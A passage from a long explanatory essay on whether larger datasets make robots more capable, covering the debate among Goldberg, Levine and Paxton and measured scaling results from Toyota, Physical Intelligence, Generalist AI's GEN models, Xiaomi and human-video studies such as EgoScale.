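$$n^{-(1-1/s)}$$

If $s$ is 2, reducing that chance to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. If $s$ is 1.25, it takes 100,000 times as much. These values are only illustrative, and I don't know of any measurement of $s$ for housework. Paxton borrows Sumedh Sontakke's description of robotics as having a "long and fat" tail of unusual problems, with many distinct problems that each come up quite often. That would correspond to a low $s$.

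Rare situations are at least as much of a problem for conventional engineering as for learning from data. Rus pointed out that recordings of real life capture some of them, while a programmer has to anticipate each one. Trained robots can also handle some new situations. The towel-folding policy trained by Lin and colleagues usually succeeded in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar towels. A robot that gets stuck can request help from a remote operator, as Waymo's taxis do in unfamiliar circumstances.

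A robot can ask for help only if it notices the problem in time and can wait safely. A taxi can often stop, but a robot tipping a pan of hot oil can't just stop midway. Park's argument is therefore strong against leaving robots unattended with dangerous things, but much weaker against the claim that large datasets will give robots broad, useful skill.

### Goldberg's engineering-first proposal

Goldberg calls conventional methods "good old-fashioned engineering". They include calculating the joint angles that put a gripper in a given place, planning a path around obstacles, and filtering noise out of sensor readings. Engineers can test each part separately and replace it when a better one is available. In his *Science Robotics* editorial, published with the debate, Goldberg proposes using these methods to get the data needed for learning.

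A company starts with a job such as sorting parcels, in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings mostly stay the same. Its engineers combine learned parts with conventional ones until the robot is reliable enough to sell. Customers then pay for the robot's work, people deal with its occasional failures, and the company records everything. It uses the recordings to improve the robot and to develop a related skill, which it also sells. Goldberg's example is his own company, Ambi Robotics, which went from sorting parcels to stacking them. Each new skill brings more robots and more varied data, until there is enough data to train a general-purpose robot. People in the industry call this loop a data flywheel.

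The amount of data needed is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Ten thousand robots working without a break would record 100,000 years of data in a decade. Ambi Robotics expects its fleet to pass 500,000 hours, or 57 years, by the end of 2026. The company also says that its stacking machine reached the market three times faster than its sorting machine because engineers could reuse existing skills. This is some evidence that one skill makes the next easier to develop. But a company's second product usually takes less time than its first, and Ambi already had software, staff and customers by then. Stacking parcels is also very similar to sorting them.

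Paxton objects that working robots mostly record what they can already do. Customers want success rates of roughly 97% to 99.9%, and the easiest way to reach them is to constrain the task, but a tightly constrained task produces little data that would help with the next one. Useful failures also become scarce as the robot improves, since developers have only one failure to study in every 50 attempts at 98% success and one in every thousand at 99.9%. Paxton illustrates the resulting slow progress with a Xiaomi robot that took about four months to go from 90.2% to 98% success at inserting self-tapping nuts.

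I think this objection is right about the last step of Goldberg's plan. The earlier steps can make a robot better at handling parcels, and can pay for themselves, without producing the variety that a general robot needs. His own comparison of Tesla and Waymo supports the objection. If 50 times the miles did not give Tesla the better self-driving car, I see little reason to expect millions of hours of handling parcels to produce a robot that can cook.

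Paxton allows two exceptions. Driving is a single task so valuable that endless data about it is worth collecting, and robots in homes keep encountering new situations. Companies such as 1X and Weave Robotics put robots in homes and have people steer them remotely when the robots can't manage a task. But the robots need a lot of help because homes are so varied, and Paxton calls this an "excruciating" way to gather the right data. He still expects the growing number of robots to solve the problem eventually, provided the robots do interesting things and companies share the recordings.

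### Levine on substitutes for robot data

Sergey Levine, who led Google's 2016 grasping study and later co-founded Physical Intelligence, also wants robots to learn from their work. He told Patel in September 2025 that he thinks less about when general robots will be finished than about when this flywheel starts, which "could be very soon". He acknowledged the trade-off that worries Paxton: the more narrowly a company defines a robot's job, the sooner it can deploy the robot.

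His distinctive argument in 2025 was against relying on substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation, videos of people and handheld grippers. A person has to decide how any substitute corresponds to the robot, for example which human hand position matches which gripper position. The robot can then learn from the substitute only behaviour that works in both settings. A person might lift a mug by hooking one finger through the handle, which a two-fingered gripper can't copy.

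Levine expects this problem to get worse as models improve. A model might be trained on simulated mugs, which never slip from a light grip, and on a few real mugs, which sometimes do. A small network may not distinguish the simulated images from the real ones, so it applies what it learned in simulation to real mugs. A more capable network can tell them apart and learn a separate behaviour for each, so less of what it learned in simulation carries over. Engineers can try to hide the differences, but this deprives the model of information and some of its ability to generalise. Levine therefore wants substitutes to supplement a large stock of real robot experience, much as web data does, rather than replace it.

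The argument is plausible, but it doesn't settle how much real experience a robot needs. A tennis player learns most of the game through drills, which aren't matches either, and then needs some matches. The policies that Lin and colleagues trained on handheld-gripper data usually worked on a real arm. That is a small-scale counterexample to Levine's prediction, which concerns large models trained on many tasks. Each policy learned a single task, and the handheld gripper was much like the robot's own. Teleoperated recordings are also imperfect, since they show how a person moves while steering a machine they can't feel. Even Vedder, who works at Physical Intelligence, wants robots to do their reinforcement learning in simulation.

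Levine has kept to this view. He told The Peterman Post that machine learning works at scale, but "you have to scale the right thing". On the podcast Automated in 2026, he said a robot learns most from tasks just beyond what it can already do. That strengthens Paxton's objection to the flywheel, because a robot that succeeds at sorting parcels 99.9% of the time rarely encounters such a task.

### Who has changed their mind

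The debaters argued assigned sides, so they had less to retract. Tedrake said afterwards that robots will probably need both data and models, and that "which takes the lead, and when, remains unsettled". As far as I know, none of the six has reversed their view since. The clearest change of view came from Paxton, who was not one of the debaters. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, he describes a "pretty dramatic shift" from favouring planning and hand-designed modules to expecting training to shape most of the system. He credits cheap arms and handheld grippers, which made data much easier to collect.

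Goldberg has changed his numbers and his method but kept his middle position. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said humanoid robots would not be working as surgeons or butlers even in ten years. A year later he told Scallan that robotics had between 10 and 100 years of data, up from the single year in his editorial. By his measure, the gap had shrunk from 100,000-fold to between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold, but he still thought it was too large to wait for it to close.

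Goldberg had expected human engineers to build the conventional parts of each system until late 2025, when his students showed him how well language models could write programs for robots. *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, gives much of that work to AI coding agents. The agents choose from a library of 51 skills, some learned and some conventional, and connect them into a program. They then test the program in simulation and revise the parts that fail. Chen and colleagues report much higher success rates than learned policies such as π0.5 on tasks like packing groceries. The agents had an advantage, because the method assumes a fixed workspace and three-dimensional models of every object.

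Ambi has tried a similar approach on its working robots. Lorica reports that Ambi's agents studied 500 production events and proposed three fixes in about ten hours. In ten days of trials in customers' warehouses, two of the fixes slowed the robots down and the third sped them up by 4.2 packages an hour. If agents make it cheap enough to set up a robot for a new job, companies could deploy robots on many more kinds of work, and the flywheel would produce some of the variety that Paxton says it lacks. So far, the agents have worked on jobs with known objects in fixed surroundings.

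## 2025 and 2026: measured gains from larger robot datasets

The speakers at the ICRA debate had little controlled evidence that practising some tasks makes a robot better at others. Two months later, the Toyota Research Institute published an experiment that provided some of this evidence. Companies soon began reporting results from datasets more than a hundred times as large as Toyota's.

### Pretraining compared with starting from scratch

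*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compares robot policies with and without pretraining. Toyota's researchers pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including public data and more than 500 tasks of their own, then post-trained it on one task at a time. For each task, they also trained a policy of the same design from scratch on the same demonstrations of that task.

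The testing was unusually careful. The policies ran in random order, and the person running a physical trial didn't know which one was controlling the robot. Before each attempt, testers lined up the objects with a picture of the starting scene overlaid on the camera view, so every policy faced the same arrangement. Each policy got 50 attempts per task in each set of conditions, and there were 1,800 physical trials in all.

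Pretraining helped overall, both on tasks in the pretraining data and on new ones, but the gains on individual tasks were less consistent. The pretrained policy was compared with a policy trained from scratch on five difficult new tasks with real robots, such as installing a bicycle rotor and slicing an apple. It had a clearly higher success rate on two of the tasks and completed more of the work on four. The policy trained from scratch never succeeded in setting a breakfast table. A pretrained policy given only 15% of the table-setting demonstrations completed more of that task than the policy trained from scratch did with all of them.

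Pretraining helped more when conditions changed. The pretrained policy was clearly better on three of 16 familiar simulated tasks in ordinary conditions, and on ten of the 16 after the researchers altered the scene.

The Toyota team also varied the number of pretraining tasks, which Lin and colleagues had not done. They pretrained models on a quarter, half and all of their own tasks, and then on all of those plus public data from Open X-Embodiment. When the models had few demonstrations of a new task, each increase in pretraining data helped the robot complete more of it. This is fairly direct evidence that pretraining on a wider range of tasks makes new ones easier to learn. However, the test ran in simulation and measured partial progress, and adding tasks also added hours of data, so the gains could have come from either the variety or the amount. The researchers also suggest that a team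 with plenty of demonstrations of its own task may need less pretraining.

On one simulated task, however, turning a cup upside down, the pretrained policy did worse after post-training than the policy trained from scratch, succeeding only 33.5% of the time. In 89 of its 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. Without any post-training, the pretrained model also did worse overall than single-task policies in ordinary physical trials. Toyota's researchers later found a mistake in how they had scaled the numbers in the pretraining data, which may explain part of that shortfall. Pretraining on 1,700 hours of data reduced the amount of new data the robot needed to learn a task, but it still needed some.

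### How many homes are enough

A few months earlier, Physical Intelligence had tested a different kind of variety, the number of locations in the training data. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) started with a model pretrained on recordings from other robots, then post-trained versions of it on data that wheeled robots with arms had recorded in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of distinct samples, regardless of the number of locations.

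The tests took place in mock homes that were absent from the training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed. Its score was roughly the share of steps it completed, over ten attempts per chore. Scores generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained in 104 locations did about as well as one whose training data included the test homes.

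For these chores, training on recordings from about a hundred homes seems to remove most of the disadvantage of working in a new one. Most of the remaining failures must have other causes, which recordings from more homes might not fix. Black and colleagues describe cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open, an arm that blocked the camera's view of a spill, and a robot that kept opening and closing a drawer while putting things away.

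The wheeled robots had recorded only about 400 hours of data, or about four hours per location. But this result depended heavily on other data. In the first stage of training the full π0.5 model, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing housework, including other robots and the web. Policies trained without those sources did much worse, even when their training data included the test homes. Unfamiliar kinds of objects also remained harder to handle than new examples of familiar kinds, and performance on them improved more slowly as locations were added.

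### Collecting demonstrations without a robot

Taking a robot to a hundred homes is slow, so companies that wanted far more data looked for ways to collect it without a robot. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) introduced a handheld gripper with a camera, now usually called a UMI gripper. A person does the task with the gripper's jaws instead of their fingers. The device saves everything in one standard video file, so people with no robotics training can record demonstrations anywhere and send them in. Robots trained on this data learned to wash a dish, fold a sweater with two arms, and sort objects by tossing them.

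According to *RDT2* (2026), the device records the gripper's position, orientation and opening width. If the gripper moves 3 centimetres forward while its jaws close from 8 centimetres to 5, software pairs those changes with the camera image from the start of the movement. This gives the same kind of training example as teleoperation. A robot arm fitted with matching jaws and camera captures nearly the same image, and its control software calculates the joint angles that will produce the same movement.

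Engineers at Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, aligned the axes of all their handheld grippers and robots, so that moving the hand forward produces similar numbers on each. This reduces the problem of inconsistent conventions in Open X-Embodiment, where the same seven numbers could move two robots differently.

The original device was not reliable enough for large-scale data collection. *RDT2* made it more rigid and improved its tracking, then used it to collect more than 10,000 hours of data in over 100 households. π0's whole private dataset is about the same size, but collecting it required seven kinds of robot setup.

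Levine warned that a robot can learn from substitute data only the behaviors that work both where the data was collected and on the robot. A person using a handheld gripper can't hook a mug with one finger, but can still hold the gripper at angles that a robot's arm can't reach. Even so, *HiFi-UMI* (2026) reports that accurate handheld-gripper recordings could replace teleoperated demonstrations in post-training as well as in pretraining. The mismatch Levine described seems manageable when the recording device closely resembles the robot's hand, though his concern was about very large models trained on many tasks.

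### GEN-0 and the size of the model

Generalist AI, founded in 2024 according to The Robot Report, announced GEN-0 in November 2025. The model was pretrained on 270,000 hours of manipulation data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, about 160 times as much as Toyota used. Generalist AI was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, enough to match Toyota's entire dataset in little more than a day. People recorded the pretraining data using wearable devices, with no robot present.

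Nobody had run this kind of experiment during Google's years of collecting data. Generalist AI trained models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted movements in a long task left out of pretraining. In one of the first results, the 1-billion-parameter models soon stopped improving, however much more pretraining they got. The 6-billion-parameter models kept improving, and the 7-billion-parameter models did better still. The company calls the stalling "ossification", a term from research on language models, where it had appeared in models with only about 10 million parameters.

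If this finding holds generally, the small networks Google used during its years of data collection would have improved little with much more data. RT-1's network was about a thirtieth the size of the 1-billion-parameter model that stalled here. But Generalist AI reports no models between 1 and 6 billion parameters, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. It may also differ for another company's model design or data.

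Generalist AI then tested whether the gains from pretraining lasted through post-training. It pretrained models on different amounts of data and post-trained each on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. Prediction error fell on all 16 as pretraining data grew. In blind tests on real robots, average success rates rose too.

One set of models was post-trained on only 5.6 hours of task-specific data, and another on more than 550 hours. More pretraining clearly helped the models with 5.6 hours, but the best results, with success rates as high as 99%, came from using the full pretraining dataset and all the task-specific data. Different people recorded the data for the two stages in different places, so the models weren't simply repeating what they had already seen. In both this study and an earlier one by Toyota, which used far less data, pretraining made task-specific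 data more effective but didn't replace it.

### What GEN-0's scaling law predicts

Generalist AI fitted a power law to these results. For a fixed amount of post-training on one set of tasks, the movement-prediction error is

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for that set of tasks. The company uses the formula to forecast, for example, the error on sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes after pretraining on a billion sequences.

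If $\alpha$ in such a law were 0.1, an illustrative value close to the 0.095 for language, ten times as much data would multiply the error by $10^{-0.1}$, or about 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Halving the error would take $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much data. A company that started with 270,000 hours and added 10,000 a week would need more than 500 years to collect that much. To halve the error sooner, it would have to collect data much faster, collect more useful data or improve its training methods.

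Generalist AI concludes that the quality and variety of data matter more than volume. It compared eight pretraining datasets from three suppliers, some containing set tasks and others recordings of people doing whatever they liked. After post-training on ten long tasks, the models pretrained on the best and worst datasets differed in error by less than 5% on each group of tasks. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, reducing error by 5% takes about 1.6 times as much data, so choosing a better dataset can save money on data collection. Halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

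The comparison is stronger evidence for the value of data quality than for the value of variety. Error fell by only about 1% as one supplier's recordings became more open-ended, and combining that supplier's two more varied datasets gave higher error than using either one alone. Generalist AI doesn't list the size of each dataset, so readers can't check how much the amount of data contributed.

### Prediction error and success

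A lower prediction error would matter less if robots didn't complete more tasks. Lin and colleagues had already found a policy with a higher prediction error but a better score. One reason is that the average error gives every moment equal weight, although a few moments decide whether the task succeeds.

In an invented example, two policies fold a box over 600 recorded moments. The first is off by 2 millimetres throughout, so its average squared error is 4. The second is off by 1 millimetre for 590 moments and by 10 millimetres for the ten moments when the gripper closes on the flap. Its average squared error is lower, at 2.65, but it misses the flap and the box stays open.

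Prediction error can also penalise a good movement. If a demonstrator turned a box clockwise, a policy that turns it the other way gets a large error even if it folds the box perfectly. Generalist AI therefore uses a second measure, reverse KL divergence, which is low when the movements a model proposes are close to what a person did. The company found that models with high prediction error but low reverse KL divergence tended to propose a wider range of movements, which may make them better starting points for later reinforcement learning.

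Even if lower error goes with higher success, success can change abruptly. A peg that fits a hole with 1 millimetre to spare won't go in when the gripper is 3 or even 2 millimetres off, but it goes in every time once the error is below 1 millimetre. Error can therefore fall smoothly while the success rate stays flat for a long period and then suddenly improves. *HiFi-UMI* also warns that lower error on data like the pretraining set doesn't necessarily mean wider competence. On ten unfamiliar tasks, the benefit of more pretraining depended on which kinds of interaction the pretraining data contained.

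### Success rates as handheld data grows

Xiaomi's curve is the most useful published so far because it reports success rates of real robots. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings from more than 1,700 settings, including homes, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. There was too much data to label by hand, so software cut the recordings into clips of equal length, and an existing AI model described how the grippers and objects moved in each. The labelling took about two weeks.

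Post-training used about 10,000 hours of data, including more than 7,200 hours recorded on robots in homes. At this stage the model had to learn to control actual robot arms. It also had to learn to follow ordinary requests, such as to tidy the sofa, because the pretraining labels had only described changes in the scene.

The scaling experiments in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used about 20,000 of the 100,000 hours because computation was expensive. The engineers pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of those hours, then gave every version the same post-training. The robots did four tasks from the post-training data, in places and with objects that were new to them: tidying shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa.

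| Handheld-gripper hours in pretraining | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours doubled the success rate, and each later doubling of the data added less. The failure rate fell more steadily, from 47% to 25% over three doublings, or by about 19% with each doubling. That is slower than the 28% to 44% drop that Lin and colleagues got by doubling the number of places or objects for a single task. But Xiaomi's robots were doing four household jobs, and the company was adding general recordings rather than demonstrations of those jobs.

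If failures kept falling at that rate, pretraining on all 100,000 hours would give a success rate of about 85%. The scaling experiments stopped at 20,000 hours, so they don't test this forecast. Reaching 99% would take roughly 800 million hours, close to the 877 million in Goldberg's comparison with text. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it suggests that adding general pretraining data is a very inefficient way to make a robot reliable, compared with collecting more data for the job itself.

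The 2,500-hour and 5,000-hour datasets were too small for this model. Its error on unseen recordings fell at first, then rose as it began to memorise the training set. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the error kept falling. Most open robot datasets are smaller than 5,000 hours, so disappointing results from large models trained on only one of them may be weak evidence of what a much larger collection could do.

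Making the model bigger also helped. The model with 2.6 billion parameters succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 75% for the one with 5 billion and 79% for the one with 10.5 billion. Prediction error varied more with the amount of data than with model size, and Xiaomi's engineers concluded that data was the greater limit on performance. Their results fit with GEN-0's if a model needs a few billion parameters to make use of the data and benefits less from growing beyond that.

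Xiaomi also tested how quickly the model could learn four tasks missing from its own robot data, such as refilling a printer and loading a washing machine. It succeeded in 75% of attempts with 36 hours of demonstrations in total, and in 85% with 144 hours. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 40% and 53% with the same amounts of data, so Xiaomi's model did better with 36 hours than π0.5 did with 144. Each model had only ten attempts per task, but the gap is too large to be mostly luck. Pretraining data can't account for the whole gap, because the models also differed in design and training method.

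### GEN-1 and the 99% figure

At best, Xiaomi's robots completed about four in five attempts in unfamiliar rooms. In April 2026, Generalist AI announced GEN-1, a model pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of data, again recorded without robots. It also used about one hour of robot data for each task. On a different kind of test from Xiaomi's, the company reported an average success rate of 99% for GEN-1, compared with 64% for GEN-0. These averages match the figures for the three tasks it reports separately.

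| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The robots also worked for long stretches without help. They serviced vacuums and folded boxes more than 200 times in a row, packed more than 100 phones, and packed blocks 1,800 times. Another folded 86 T-shirts, and one sorted car parts into kits for over an hour. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier models took about 34. Generalist AI thinks this is partly because people wearing recording devices move at a natural speed, while teleoperators move slowly. The robot also learned from its own practice and could work faster than its demonstrations.

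In this table, the comparison between no pretraining and GEN-0 is the best evidence on the effect of data. Generalist AI used the GEN-0 design for both and changed only whether the model had been pretrained, and pretraining raised the average success rate by 45 percentage points. The further rise to 99% is much harder to attribute to any one change, because GEN-1 had roughly twice as much data as GEN-0 but also more computation, improved pretraining, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model on the robot. With the illustrative exponent of 0.1, going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would reduce prediction error by only 6%. A small reduction in error could conceivably have a large effect on success, but the new methods probably account for much of the rise.

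The 99% figure covers simple tasks that the robots repeated many times after training on each one. It doesn't show how GEN-1 would do in an unfamiliar kitchen or on a chore with dozens of steps. Generalist AI says that some tasks it tried fell short of 99%, and that others would need more reliability or speed than GEN-1 offers to be useful. Even the long runs leave some doubt about reliability, because a hundred successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 3%.

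The result is nevertheless strong evidence that robots can learn dexterity without relying only on data from one machine. Generalist AI has shown for a handful of jobs that one hour is enough for a new arm and a new job together. If that is usually true, it would largely meet the third test of a breakthrough, that a new body shouldn't need its own huge dataset.

The company also warns that the training that lets a robot improvise, such as by shaking a bag to settle its contents, may lead it to do something the customer didn't want.

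### Learning from one demonstration

With GEN-1.5, announced in August 2026, Generalist AI reduced the data needed for a new task from an hour to a few seconds. The model's input covers the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings. To teach it a task, a person inserts one recorded demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, into that input. The robot then attempts the task immediately, without any change to the model's parameters. Language models can learn from a worked example in a similar way. Generalist AI says it didn't train GEN-1.5 specifically to learn from demonstrations like this.

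Over ten short tasks, including opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. The company then trained the model on five minutes of demonstrations per task (about 50 recordings), adjusting its parameters ten times, and the average rose to 83%. Robot models typically need tens of thousands of adjustments to learn a new task. These ten changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model already had most of the skill it needed.

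After training on demonstrations of someone sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot also used a banana as a brush. Given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist AI searched the descriptions of nearly 1.9 million pretraining scenes and found nothing closely resembling either behaviour. Demonstrations from a simulator also worked as prompts for the real robot, although the pretraining data contained no simulated data.

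GEN-1.5 comes closer than any earlier result here to Paxton's standard of a robot that learns a task from one example. But the tasks last only seconds, and Generalist AI describes skills learned this way as more brittle than those learned through further training. If each step succeeded 83% of the time, a chore of five such steps would succeed about 39% of the time. At 59% per step, it would succeed about 7% of the time. The company has shown GEN-1.5 combining two demonstrations into one continuous action, but it gives no success rates for longer chains.

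The effect of data is harder to isolate for GEN-1.5 than in GEN-0's experiments, because engineers changed the model's design and training methods during more than eight months of pretraining. Prediction error fell throughout, but nobody has published a curve showing how one-shot success changes with hours of data when everything else is held constant.

### Bad recordings, variety and unfamiliar tasks

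Physical Intelligence took another approach to new tasks, using more varied data and giving the model more information about each recording. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) describes a vision-language-action model with 5 billion parameters. The model's training data include clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts, recordings of robots running earlier policies, video of people and material from the web.

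Behavioural cloning normally leaves out failed attempts, because the policy would learn to copy them. The researchers were able to use failures by labelling recordings with their duration, their quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and where the robot made mistakes. When the robot works, the software sets these labels to quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time. The model can avoid bad folding because it has learned what it looks like.

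To test the idea, Ai and colleagues ranked their demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. With the labels, performance kept improving as the data grew, even though average quality fell. Without the labels, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the robot perform worse. Whether more data helps therefore depends partly on how well the model can distinguish good examples from bad ones.

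Variety in the data also mattered. The researchers trained one model without the fifth of their data that covered the greatest range of tasks, and another without a random fifth, so both had the same amount of data. Removing the varied fifth reduced performance much more on short tasks that the robot had not practised. RT-1's retraining experiments had also suggested that variety matters, with a model less than a hundredth of the size.

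In the most striking result, a Physical Intelligence model folded shirts with two large industrial arms, succeeding 80% of the time. The company had recorded other tasks on these arms, but its folding demonstrations came from smaller, lighter ones. Ten experienced teleoperators folding shirts with the large arms for the first time succeeded 80.6% of the time, and would presumably have improved with practice. The model approached the cloth from straight above, while people using the small arms had tilted the gripper. Because the training data included both kinds of arm, the task was easier than controlling a robot absent from that data.

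Ai and colleagues put success rates often above 90% for familiar tasks, and at 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them. They also admit that it is hard to tell which tasks are really unfamiliar because the dataset is so large. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's shorter account of the model, describes a test in which a robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. A search of the training data turned up two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related material from DROID.

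The robot did only part of the job when given just the general instruction. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The engineers then used those spoken instructions to train a part of the system that chooses the next step, after which the robot could work alone. Nobody had to record new arm movements, so a few conversations may replace a teleoperation session for some tasks, but only if the robot already knows how to carry out each step.

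π0.7 was still the latest model named in Physical Intelligence's list of releases in late October 2026. That month the company began offering its newest models to other businesses through an online service, which Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes. Customers upload recordings from their own robots, post-train a model on them and run it over the internet. The robot maker Almond spent four days on this before its two-armed machine could smooth the rough edges of spacers that go into its own assembly. Another customer uses a model to drive a wheel loader that fills dump trucks.

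The service's customers still have to collect demonstrations, train and test the robot, and record more data where it fails. Four days is quick for a factory job, but the process takes much more work than showing a robot a task once and leaving it to work.

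## 2026: human video as a substitute for robot data

People already work with their hands all day, and a head-mounted camera can film them without a robot or a special gripper. In 2026 several laboratories trained robot models largely on this first-person, or egocentric, video. HumanNet, one of the biggest collections, combines a million hours of first-person and third-person video, twice as much as GEN-1 was trained on.

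New human recordings also take less labour to make than robot recordings, but a robot may need more of them to learn a task. *λ0* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, measured the labour for two tasks, closing a laptop and pulling a curtain. A human demonstration took 33 person-seconds on average, including set-up and resets. Teleoperating a humanoid robot took 141, partly because it required two people. A robot trained on 200 human demonstrations of each task scored 53%, while one trained on 50 teleoperated demonstrations scored 60%. Both sets took about two hours of labour per task, so using human recordings did not improve performance on these tasks for the same amount of work. However, human video can be recorded without a robot, and a great deal of it already exists.

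### From a hand on video to a robot's movement

Video doesn't measure movements directly, so software has to estimate them. It first works out how the camera moved, because a still hand drifts across the picture when the wearer turns their head. It then locates 21 points on each hand.

The next step is to express the motion in terms a robot can use. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, describe the arm's movement by how far the wrist has moved and turned since the start of a short sequence:

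$$\Delta W_t = W_0^{-1} W_t$$

Here $W_t$ is the wrist's position and orientation at moment $t$. A 10-centimetre reach in the direction the hand is pointing is represented by the same numbers in any kitchen, whichever way the person faces. For the fingers, a program finds the joint angles, within the robot's limits, that bring a 22-joint robot hand closest to the person's pose.

A two-fingered gripper needs only one number. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, calculate it from the distance $d$ between thumb and index finger:

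$$g = \frac{d - d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}} - d_{\text{closed}}}$$

If 2 centimetres counts as closed and 10 as open, a distance of 6 centimetres means a half-open gripper.

In human datasets, as in Open X-Embodiment, the same numbers can represent different movements. Ma and colleagues pretrained two models on the same 1,000 hours of data from four sources, one with the sources' axes aligned and one with the original numbers. After identical robot training, the model pretrained on aligned data succeeded 52% of the time against new backgrounds, compared with 43% for the other.

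The last step is to train on some robot data. Zheng and colleagues recorded people and a robot doing 344 tabletop tasks, using the same camera positions and motion-tracking gloves for both. This matched set has about 50 hours of human data and only 4 hours of robot data. They trained the model on it after pretraining and before training on demonstrations of each final task.

### EgoScale's curve

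Zheng and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, pretrained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of video, mostly filmed in ordinary homes, shops and workplaces. They tested it on five difficult tasks using a wheeled humanoid robot: rolling up a shirt, taking one card from a deck, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. The robot had 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each task except shirt rolling, for which it had 20.

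To measure the effect of scale, they pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, skipped the matched data, and post-trained each model directly on the robot tasks. The error in predicting hand movements in unseen human video closely followed

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

The line accounts for 99.83% of the variation in error between the five models ($R^2 = 0.9983$). The paper defines $D$ as hours, but the formula would then give a negative squared error beyond about 3,000 hours, so $D$ is presumably in thousands of hours. If so, error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002.

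The robot's average task completion also rose, from 0.30 to 0.71, and neither curve flattened between 1,000 and 20,000 hours. Prediction error was a poor guide to performance in Lin and colleagues' pouring experiment, but the policies there differed in training method. These models differed only in the amount of video they were trained on, so their errors are easier to compare.

The formula fits closely, but it has two constants and only five data points, and Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond them. Both curves must flatten eventually, because the formula reaches zero error at roughly 3 million hours and task completion, at its average pace, would reach a perfect score at about 170,000 hours. Task completion also includes partial credit, so a robot that picks up the tongs earns 0.4 even if it doesn't move the fruit.

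The four hours of matched robot data made the most difference when demonstrations were scarce. Given one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the robot folded shirts successfully 88% of the time and unscrewed water bottles 55% of the time. Models failed if their training left out either the large human dataset or the matched set. The matched set contained other kinds of folding, so folding a shirt wasn't an entirely new skill.

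### Open-HumanWAM and changed surroundings

Ma and colleagues tested pretraining on up to 50,000 hours of human video, using a model that predicts both future video and movements. They then post-trained the model on 50 demonstrations of each of 50 two-armed tasks in a simulator called RoboTwin 2.0. Their best model pretrained only on human video succeeded 92.08% of the time when the test scenes matched the demonstrations, and 68.88% when the simulator randomised the backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height.

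That is a large drop for tasks the robot had already learned, but it would have been far larger without human video. In a separate series with a simpler training recipe, nearly all the benefit of human video appeared when the scenes changed. Success in familiar scenes stayed between 87% and 89% with or without it.

| Human video in pretraining | New backgrounds and surfaces | Everything randomised |
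|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

On the fully randomised test, the last tenfold increase in video added 10.7 percentage points. At that rate, matching the 88% in familiar scenes would take around 800 million hours of video. A better training recipe, with wrist cameras and twice as many rounds of robot training, accounts for most of the difference between 42.9% and 68.88%. Like Xiaomi's handheld-gripper recordings, human video is valuable, but adding more of it improves a robot's reliability slowly.

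The benefit carried over to a physical robot. After a change of tablecloth or lighting, the robot completed 27 of 40 attempts at tasks such as folding a towel and tidying a desk, compared with one without pretraining on human video.

Ma and colleagues also compared human and robot data hour for hour. The robot data came mostly from AgiBot World and ABC-130K, two of the large uniform collections. Human video gave better results at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 hours, and 1,000 hours of human video beat 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Probably much of the reason is that people do more in an hour than teleoperators, and in more places. The comparison slightly favored human video, because the models saw only the head camera during pretraining and robot datasets often include close-up views from the wrists.

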